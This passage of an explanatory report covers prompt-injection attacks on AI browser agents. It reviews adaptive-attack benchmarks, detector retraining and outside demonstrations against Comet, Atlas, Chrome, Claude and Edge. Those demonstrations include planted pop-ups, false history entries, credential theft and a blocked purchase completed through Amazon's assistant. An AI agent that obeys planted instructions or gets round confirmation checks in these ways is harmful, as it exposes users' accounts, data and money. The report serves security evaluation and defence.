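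| Result for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged injection succeeded (% of tasks) | 4.00 | 1.37 |
| Attack succeeded within 8 attempts (% of tasks) | 78.91 | 60.35 |
| Attack succeeded within 64 attempts (% of tasks) | 93.55 | 84.18 |
| Changed files, messages or accounts within 64 attempts (% of tasks with that goal) | 82.13 | 66.67 |
| Average attempts, counting a failed search as 64 | 9.73 | 16.98 |

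The detector flagged 94.53 per cent of the pages with unchanged injections and cut the attacks' success rate by about two-thirds. When an attacker had 64 attempts, it cut the success rate by only a tenth. If a company published only the results for unchanged injections, they would be accurate but would give customers much too favourable an impression of the detector.

Of the 862 attacks that eventually succeeded, 848 were on pages the detector had let through. The other 14 succeeded even though the detector had blocked the page. In some of these, the attacker's goal was to disrupt the user's task, and blocking the page may itself have disrupted it.

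In 182 of the 194 successful attacks on files, messages or accounts, the agent also finished the user's task, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would have missed nearly all of these attacks.

Monitoring therefore helps most against attackers who try only once or a few times. It made the persistent attacker use about 75 per cent more attempts, but the detector also blocked some harmless pages by mistake. Someone practising on their own copy of the browser might still find 17 attempts easy to make.

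The test covers one detector and one agent, which was among the easier ones to fool. The detector was also trained on pages from the same benchmark, which probably helped its results. Pairing the detector with Sonnet 5 might have worked better, since text that got past the detector would still have to fool a more resistant model.

### How repetition turns a small risk into a large one

If each attempt has the same chance p of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

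P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n attempts fail. With p = 1 per cent, the formula gives the attacker the chance mentioned earlier, about 63 per cent after 100 attempts. The attacker has an even chance after 69 attempts and a 95 per cent chance after 299. If a better defence cuts p to 0.1 per cent, the chance after 100 attempts falls to about 10 per cent, but it rises to about 63 per cent after 1,000.

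The formula helps explain why a 1 per cent rate isn't reassuring, but its forecasts can be badly wrong. The next table uses the success rate of unchanged injections against each agent as p, and compares the formula's result for 64 attempts with what BrowseSafe-Adapt achieved.

| Model running the agent | First attempt (%) | Formula for 64 attempts (%) | Observed within 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
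| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05 | 73 | 30.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 27 | 65.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00 | 93 | 93.55 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59 | 32 | 95.41 |

The formula greatly underestimates the risk for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 because the attacker uses each failure to write a better attack. Later attempts can therefore be much more likely to succeed than the first.

Applying the average success rate to every task overestimates the risk for Sonnet 5, because some tasks are more vulnerable than others. Suppose an attack has a 2 per cent chance per attempt on half of all tasks and no chance on the other half, for an average of 1 per cent. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker would succeed on about 87 per cent of the vulnerable half, or about 43 per cent of all tasks. If every task had a 1 per cent chance, the figure would be 63 per cent. For a given average rate, differences between tasks always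 lower the share on which repeated attempts succeed.

The results for Flash-Lite show both effects, and the close match at 64 attempts is a coincidence. At eight attempts, the formula gives 28 per cent, but the attacker had already succeeded on 78.91 per cent of tasks. It then needed 56 more attempts per task to add 15 percentage points, because the remaining tasks were the hard ones.

Attack outcomes are also not independent when many people's agents read the same page, because many of those agents run on the same model. Suppose 100 users visit a page with an attack that succeeds 1 per cent of the time on average. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one user is harmed would be about 63 per cent. With a shared model, that chance may be much lower, but an attack that works may harm dozens of users at once.

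Defenders can change the odds too. A website can remove a malicious review, and a developer can update the detector after the first few alarms. Later attempts then face a stronger defence, so the formula overstates the attacker's chance of success.

### Pop-ups that hide where they lead

BrowseSafe-Adapt tested a detector that reads text. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that agents see in screenshots. Its benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, appeared in November 2026 and has 360 pages based on ten real websites. Each page shows a pop-up that looks like an ordinary website notice. The pop-up's button leads somewhere harmful, but the destination is only in the page's code, so a defence that looks only at the screenshot can't see it.

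The researchers, from the University of Utah, tested two kinds of agent. One sees only screenshots. The other also gets a list of the page's buttons, links and form fields. They measured how far each attack progressed:

- Diversion means that the agent reached the attacker's page.
- Engagement means that it clicked, typed or otherwise interacted there.
- Compromise means that it typed something into the attacker's sign-in form, granted a permission or requested a harmful file.

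Engagement and compromise count only if they happen before the defence raises an alarm or blocks an action. Some pop-ups start a download directly instead of opening a page, so only compromise applies to them.

Separating the levels helps show what a defence achieved. Without any defence, the agent with the list of page elements reached the attacker's page every time but interacted with it in only 84.7 per cent of runs, so about 15 per cent of those attacks stalled on their own. A test that recorded only whether the attack succeeded might have credited a defence with stopping them.

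The researchers tested 11 defences on that agent and 10 on the screenshot-only agent, which can't use a detector that needs the page's text. Some defences were detectors, one checked whether each proposed action fitted the user's task, and others added warnings or examples to the agent's prompt. The adaptive attacker received a plain-language description of the defence and had up to 10 rounds per page to revise the pop-up and some of its surroundings. It learned from the defence's feedback but couldn't see the detector's code or internal numbers. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times to measure the result.

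This table gives the compromise rate, as a share of test runs, for some of the defences.

| Defence | Element list, fixed (%) | Element list, adaptive (%) | Screenshot only, fixed (%) | Screenshot only, adaptive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | – | 92.0 | – |
| WARD-2B (detector) | 87.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| SnapGuard (detector) | 15.9 | 80.6 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| DeAction (checks actions) | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 88.3 |
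| In-Context Defense (examples in the prompt) | 90.9 | 95.2 | 36.9 | 69.8 |

Averaged across all the defences, adaptive attacks compromised each kind of agent in about 92 per cent of runs. But the agents fell for the fixed pop-ups about 90 per cent of the time without any defence, and most of the defences made little difference to that rate, so attackers had little to gain by adapting.

SnapGuard was one of the few defences that worked at first. It kept the compromise rate to 15.9 per cent on the agent with the element list, but the rate rose to 80.6 per cent once attackers adapted. Nearly all its original alarms came from a check on how visually complex the screenshot was, so it had stopped the attacks mostly because of how the test pages looked, without identifying what the pop-ups were for.

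DeAction held up best on the agent with the element list, whose compromise rate rose by less than four percentage points. But it raised an alarm in 43 of that agent's 60 runs on harmless pages, so a user would probably have switched it off.

A new set of fixed attacks can also expose a weak defence. On an older benchmark whose pop-ups state the malicious task openly, WARD-2B reduced the compromise rate to zero for both kinds of agent. On AdaptiveVPI's fixed pages, before the attacker had revised anything, the rates with the same detector were 87.0 and 91.5 per cent. This suggests that its perfect score depended heavily on the attacks in the older test.

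Zhang and colleagues also took only the pages that had worked on the first model and tried them, unchanged, on two others, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B. The average compromise rate ranged from 83.9 to 94.7 per cent, depending on the model and the kind of agent. An attacker could prepare a page on one agent and use it against another. But in most cases the same pages compromised the undefended models about as often, so the result mainly shows that all these agents were easy to fool with such pop-ups.

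### Retraining the detector

When the researchers trained the WARD-2B detector on the new attacks, the compromise rate fell from 87.0 per cent to zero for the agent with the element list and from 91.5 per cent to zero for the screenshot-only agent.

But the retrained detector also flagged many harmless pop-ups. The researchers tested this by replacing the malicious notices with legitimate ones and removing the harmful destinations. The original WARD-2B flagged 1.1 per cent of these pages, while the retrained version flagged 38.9 per cent for the screenshot-only agent and 76.7 per cent for the other agent. On harmless pop-ups from the older benchmark, the rate rose from zero to more than 40 per cent for both agents.

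The detector seems to have learned, at least in part, to treat pop-ups themselves as suspicious. That would stop the attacks in this test, but many ordinary sites also show visitors a pop-up when they arrive. If an agent encountered ten harmless pop-ups during a hotel search, a detector with a 38.9 per cent false-positive rate would interrupt it about four times.

The zero is also less impressive than it looks, because the "before" figures are the ones for the fixed pages. Like any fixed test, the comparison doesn't show how the retrained detector would do against an attacker who started a new search against it. The experiment does show that a developer can close a known gap quickly if users will tolerate the false alarms. Training on many more harmless pop-ups might reduce them.

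### How closely these tests resemble real attacks

Neither benchmark tested a finished AI browser. BrowseSafe-Adapt ran commercial models that some products rely on, but in a sandbox and with at most one detector. In a product, a confirmation request or a hard limit might still stop an attack that succeeds against the model.

AdaptiveVPI is also limited by its main agents, which both run on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. AdaptiveVPI used the same model inside DeAction instead of the one DeAction's developers chose, which may have weakened the defence. The 92 per cent average is therefore a poor guide to how often the same pop-ups would work on ChatGPT or Comet. The detector results are more widely useful, because a detector that misses a malicious page doesn't protect any agent, however capable.

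The attackers in both tests had information that a criminal may not get. BrowseSafe-Adapt's attacker could see how the agent had behaved in each failed attempt and which parts of its goal it had not yet achieved. AdaptiveVPI's attacker received explanations from some of the defences. Someone who plants text in a public hotel review may learn only whether any stolen data arrived, and may wait days to find out. An attacker who tests attacks on their own subscription can see much more, including the agent's replies and any warnings, but probably not a detector's scores.

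In other ways, the tests were too easy on the defences. A criminal isn't limited to 64 attempts or ten rounds, and AdaptiveVPI's attacker was the small Qwen model. The human participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest also had limited information and feedback, but they still beat every defence they faced. The published rates don't measure how often attackers succeed today or set an upper limit on what they could achieve.

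The failure rates in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (Cohen, 2025) aren't measurements of any product that people use. According to the abstract, even the best AI browsers and extensions fail in 58 to 74 per cent of cases by the tenth round of adaptation. But the table behind that claim carries the labels "illustrative" and "projected", and Cohen acknowledges that the test agent was an in-house simulation. The table also doesn't fit his formula for how quickly attacks improve, which gives a success rate of about 50 per cent by the third round, while the table has 0 to 8 per cent for the protected browsers and extensions. The paper's fuzzing software may still be useful for finding weaknesses.

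## How did the released products fare when outsiders tested them?

The adaptive tests in the previous section ran models in sandboxes. Outside researchers have also attacked the finished products, mostly in demonstrations that show which protections an attack bypassed but not how often it succeeds. Several of these researchers work for companies that sell protection for AI browsers or agents, so they benefit when the products look unsafe.

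### Comet before its launch

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test Comet before releasing it. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes five attacks from the April 2025 audit. In each, the user asked the assistant to summarise a page that the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server.

Perplexity's security lead said the audit helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. Trail of Bits doesn't report a retest. That August, Brave demonstrated an attack that also began with a request for a summary and ended with Comet reading the user's Gmail, so the fixes had left a similar weakness in place.

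Trail of Bits published its account in February 2026, about ten months after the tests. That month, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reported finding no disclosed third-party testing of Comet and no safety evaluation specific to its agent. The index also noted that Comet continued on its own once the user started it, while ChatGPT's agent asked for approval before sensitive operations.

### What seven browsers let their agents reach

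Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested the latest stable versions of seven AI browsers on a Mac in late January and early February 2026. They wanted to learn what a successful prompt injection could do, rather than find clever ones, so they built harmless test sites and checked what each agent would read and where it would type.

Many web pages embed content from other sites, such as advertisements. The same-origin policy stops an embedded advertisement from reading the page around it. But an agent that reads both and obeys the advertisement can copy the user's private information from the page into a form that goes to the attacker. This table shows which agents met the conditions for that theft.

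| Product | Read content embedded from another site | Typed when the user asked | Typed when the page asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude extension for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

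The last column comes from a very basic test, in which the researchers told the agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas complied, while Chrome, Claude and Comet refused, apparently because of their models' training. The researchers then showed that on Atlas a page could steal content from a site embedded in it, and an embedded site could steal content from the page. They didn't find a working injection for the other three, but apart from the models' refusals, they observed nothing that would have prevented the same theft.

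OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Perplexity also declined it, according to the University of Washington. Perplexity's reason was probably the same, though the Roesner and Kohlbrenner website attributes this objection to OpenAI and Firefox. The site also lists Firefox among the companies that hadn't replied, so one of the two mentions of Firefox should probably be Perplexity. Google, Microsoft and Brave acknowledged the findings and discussed them with the researchers.

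The objection is reasonable about likelihood. A user who tells the agent to obey a page makes the attack easier, so the study can't show how often a real attack would succeed. But the researchers were studying what happens after an injection succeeds. In four of the seven products, the separation between websites then depended on how well the agent resisted planted instructions. Zenity has since shown complete attacks on all four.

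The study also provides some independent evidence that logged-out mode restricted access in practice. Atlas's agent saw personalised pages, and text that the user had typed into them, only after the researchers switched it to logged-in mode. In that mode it could even read a password displayed as dots.

The Claude extension could read hidden passwords too, and it was the only product that would run new code inside a web page. The researchers got it to do this by asking, without a prompt injection. On their website, they advise particular caution with the extension because an attacker who deceived Claude could run code on any site it can open.

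Some agents also mixed up information from different websites. Atlas, Chrome and Comet could all draw on earlier chats about other pages. When the researchers asked Comet which animals an invented person liked, it combined facts from several of their test sites. That is harmless, but the same mixing could help a fraudster who runs a fake bank site. Even without planted instructions on the page, the agent might flag the site as fraudulent during the visit, then lose track of where the information came from and later give the user the fraudster's telephone number.

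Firefox, Brave and Edge did better largely because their agents did less. Firefox sent the model only the main text of a page, and only when the user clicked a button to summarise it. Edge's assistant, Copilot, couldn't interact with websites at all, according to its own responses to the researchers. However, it was the only assistant that freely read several tabs from different sites at once. The study didn't cover the separate browser agent that Brave was testing, and Microsoft has since added more agent functions to Edge, so neither browser's result is a reliable guide to its current agent.

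*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, a June 2026 benchmark, also found that the same-origin policy, as browsers enforce it, doesn't stop agents from moving data between sites without authorisation.

### Zenity's attacks on five products

Zenity presented the largest set of complete attacks at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026. The company sells security for AI agents (SiliconANGLE, *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers*, 2026). Its researchers found more than 20 issues in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*.

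Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* contains the main demonstrations. In most of them, the user asked the agent to do something ordinary, such as accept a meeting or summarise an inbox, and the agent came across text the attacker had written. The table gives the most serious outcomes.

| Product | Harm reached | Protection involved | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Stole local files, took over a password manager and gave the attacker control of the computer | Perplexity later blocked access to local files; Zenity got around the block twice | Perplexity fixed the original flaw; Zenity reported the new ones |
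| Claude extension | Copied the user's Gmail, shared their whole Google Drive and took over three accounts | "Ask before acting" mode didn't stop the attack | Still unpatched in August, according to press reports |
| Chrome with Gemini | Gave the attacker control of the computer; deleted servers in the user's Amazon cloud account | A block on reaching programs on the user's computer failed | Google patched every reported flaw |
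| Edge with Copilot | Corrupted a database; leaked the user's browsing history | The same kind of block failed | No separate response reported |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Messaged the user's WhatsApp contacts, ordered goods and gave the attacker access to private code | Several checks failed; a block on purchases held | OpenAI said it had updated Atlas; Zenity said there was no patch |

Some of these attacks needed unusual conditions. To take over the password manager 1Password, an attacker needed its browser extension to be unlocked. The attacks that gave control of a computer used programming tools already running on it, which most people don't have. Users could lose servers on Amazon's cloud only if they were signed in to an account there.

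The attack on Claude needed much less. It started with one malicious email and a user who asked for a summary of their inbox, a natural request for such an agent, and it gave the attacker control of the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts. SC Media adds that Claude could get into accounts that also required a one-time passcode by waiting for the code to arrive by email.

Zenity says the attack worked even when Claude was set to ask before acting. It doesn't say whether Claude failed to ask or the user approved a request that looked harmless. If Claude didn't ask, Anthropic needs to fix what triggers the request. If the user approved, the request needs to show more clearly what will happen.

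SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* says Zenity reported these findings to Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2025 and early 2026, and that the vulnerabilities remained unpatched in August. By then, Anthropic had reported that no attack in its original browser test succeeded against its newest models. Both accounts may be accurate, since Zenity's report probably concerned an older model and the attacks in Anthropic's test may not have resembled Zenity's. No one appears to have published a test of Zenity's attack on the newer models, so it isn't clear whether users of the current extension are still exposed.

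Comet's file access shows how a hard limit can fail. Zenity (2026) first disclosed the problem in March. Perplexity's software then blocked the agent from opening local files, regardless of the model's output. But the rule didn't recognise every way of requesting a file, and Zenity twice found one that it had missed. The weak point this time was the rule rather than the model. Once someone finds such a gap, developers can close it more reliably than they can retrain a model.

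### Planting a false browsing history

In another group of attacks, Zenity added false entries to the browser's history. This took only one click on a malicious link, and the agent could make that click itself. The agent later treated them as facts about the user. The entries stayed until the user cleared the history by hand.

False histories produced some of the worst results in the table. After reading one, Gemini deleted the cloud servers, Copilot leaked the user's real browsing history, and Atlas added the attacker to a private project on the code-hosting site GitHub. Zenity also used false histories to steer agents towards phishing sites and towards products of the attacker's choice.

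SC Media reports that all five products were vulnerable, and that a malicious site could make it look as if the user had visited extreme pornography or researched an embarrassing illness. It also says Atlas made private GitHub projects public, which differs from Zenity's account. Zenity's version is more likely to be right because it is first-hand, but in both versions the owner lost control of who could see the code.

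Turning off ChatGPT's saved memories wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because the false entries were in the browser's own history. A browser could reduce the risk by letting its agent access the history only when the task requires it. OpenAI's Chrome extension does this by asking for approval each time.

### A purchase that Atlas blocked and Amazon's assistant completed

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls Atlas the "most hardened" AI browser the team had tested. Atlas couldn't open local files or reach programs running on the user's computer, and it had several checks on what the agent read and did.

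In the first attack, a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A stranger's comment under the post led the agent to a malicious site, and the agent then sent a phishing message to all of the user's WhatsApp contacts.

Four protections in Atlas stopped early versions of the attack. Atlas recognised the first malicious page and refused to continue, although a similarly simple page had worked against Comet. A detector caught the first version of the planted instructions. Another check halted the agent when it tried to open WhatsApp, and the agent paused to ask the user before sending a message. The researchers revised the attack after each failure until it got past all four, as the adaptive attackers in the previous section did.

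The last of the four should have been the strongest, because the user had never asked to message anyone. But the confirmation rule was part of the model's instructions, not a hard limit, so the planted text could make the model act as if the user had already agreed.

Atlas also displayed a red warning while it sent the messages, because it had classified WhatsApp as sensitive. Someone watching closely might have stopped the task, but they would have had to work out what the colour meant, since Atlas displayed no explanation with it.

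The second attack targeted the user's money. Atlas went to Amazon, where the user was signed in, put a tablet in the cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. Nothing stopped it until it reached the final purchase button, which it refused to click. The researchers tried for a couple of days to make it click the button, failed every time, and concluded that the refusal came from OpenAI's code.

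The researchers then had Atlas prompt Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus placed it using the customer's saved card. The researchers didn't need to deceive Rufus, because the request came through the customer's own session and looked like any other request from the customer.

OpenAI's block worked as designed, but it covered only one way of buying something, and Amazon offered another. To close the gap, OpenAI would have to keep its agent from ordering through any shop's assistant, which is hard to do without also blocking harmless questions about products. Blocking changes to the delivery address might be more practical, since the attacker gains little from a parcel that goes to the user's home. Amazon could also ask for the card's security code before sending an order to a new address, whether a person or an agent placed it. If the agent had been logged out, it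 would have had no saved card to use.

(SC Media says that Atlas persuaded Rufus to swap a cheap item for an Xbox. According to Zenity Labs, the order really was for a tablet, and Rufus described it as an Xbox by mistake.)

Zenity Labs reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026. On 17 February, OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments". In August, Zenity Labs wrote that there was no patch, because an agent that reads web pages and acts on them will always have this weakness. But the same month, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had deployed an update earlier in the year "to address the issue", and that the protections also covered the browser in the new ChatGPT app, according to The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts*.

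The two statements can both be true if OpenAI made these particular attacks harder without removing the underlying weakness. Neither company has published a retest showing whether the attacks still worked after the update. Such a retest would be more useful to users of the ChatGPT app than any further test of Atlas.

### Did Chrome or Atlas do better?

The reports seem to disagree about which product was safest because they were judging different things. Zenity Labs gave Atlas the most credit for its protections, while SC Media wrote that Chrome was the only one that "came out looking good" at the same presentation. Roesner and Kohlbrenner considered both risky.

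| Source | What it judged | Chrome | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity Labs | How many protections stood in the attacker's way | Fewer than Atlas | The most of any product tested |
| SC Media | What the attacks achieved, and whether the developer fixed the flaws | Hard to direct to a malicious site; every flaw patched | Ordered goods and exposed private code |
| Roesner and Kohlbrenner | What a deceived agent could reach | Met the conditions for stealing data between sites | Same, and followed the page's instructions in a basic test |

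Atlas had the most protections but still failed badly once an attacker got past them. Outsiders found serious flaws in Google's product, and Google fixed all of them and paid Zenity a $1,000 bounty. SC Media reports that the other four companies said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, didn't think they were worth fixing or already knew about them, but it doesn't say which company gave which answer.

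SC Media's praise for Chrome conflicts with Zenity's account on one point. SC Media says the researchers couldn't get Gemini to interfere with the user's local files. Zenity says Gemini gave an attacker control of the computer through a programming tool running on it. An attacker with that control could normally read and change files. Chrome may well have prevented its agent from opening files directly but left this indirect route open. If so, SC Media's statement is true but makes Chrome look safer than it was.

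Chrome did better than Atlas in Washington's basic test, because Gemini refused to follow the page's instructions and Atlas followed them. But that was one simple test, and the Indian Express reports that Zenity's researchers found all the other products easier to compromise than Atlas. A ranking would require trying the same set of attacks on every product and counting the successes, which none of the three sources did.

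Google's record of fixing flaws is probably the most useful part of this comparison for someone choosing a browser now, since Atlas has closed. It shows that the company responds to reports, but not how many similar flaws remain.

### Stolen credentials in six products

LayerX, which sells browser security, tested a partly different group of products: Atlas, Comet, the Claude extension and three smaller browsers called Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. Mascellino (2026) reported the findings on 24 June in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*.

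In each of LayerX's tests, the user asked the agent to complete a puzzle on a malicious page. LayerX reported that all six agents copied login credentials, which it had put in a GitHub project for the test, and gave them to the attacker. Its researchers said that a single confirmation request before the agent copied anything from GitHub would have stopped the attack.

OpenAI's objection to the Washington study partly applies here, because the user had asked the agent to follow the page's rules. But nobody would expect a puzzle to require a password from another website, and none of the agents treated that step as a reason to stop.

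The developers' responses varied more than their products' test results. LayerX lists the flaw as fixed in Atlas. It says Perplexity closed or ignored the report, and that the makers of the three smaller browsers never responded. For Anthropic it records only "Patch failed", which presumably means that a fix didn't stop the attack. LayerX sent most of these reports in October 2025, about eight months before publication, and sent Anthropic's about five months before.

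A user can't easily learn any of this from the product. Atlas and Comet behaved the same way in the original test, but by June one developer had fixed the problem and the other apparently hadn't.

### Malicious browser extensions

An attacker can also reach an AI browser through an extension the user installs. In September 2026, researchers showed that one extension could hijack AI features in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026). In some demonstrations, the extension could access files, sensors and browser data.

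Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found an earlier flaw of this kind that could let a malicious extension exploit Gemini in Chrome. It reported the flaw to Google, which released a fix in early January 2026. Palo Alto Networks sells a browser that it says is designed to prevent such attacks.

The user has to install the extension first, so an attacker can't reach as many people as with a comment on a popular post. But an extension that controls the assistant directly may not need to deceive the model. In that case, training the model to ignore planted instructions wouldn't help, and neither would a detector that checks only web pages. It makes more sense to install few extensions in the browser where the agent works, and companies can restrict which ones employees may add.

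### What is known about harm to real users

The harm in these tests was staged. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used no real users' data. LayerX stole credentials it had planted, and Zenity presents its attacks as demonstrations and names no outside victims.

Secondary reports can blur this distinction. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, says the flaws Zenity found caused "significant harm to users' privacy and property". An AI system wrote that summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat entries as its official view. The entry describes the Black Hat presentation, so it isn't evidence that anyone lost data or money.

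There is better evidence that people are attempting prompt injection. Most of the injections in *BrowseSafe++* came from the live web, though the study didn't report how many had harmed the users whose agents first encountered them.

Some real cases may also go unrecognised. In Zenity's attack on the password manager, Comet appeared to finish the user's task, so a victim might report the loss as an ordinary stolen password.
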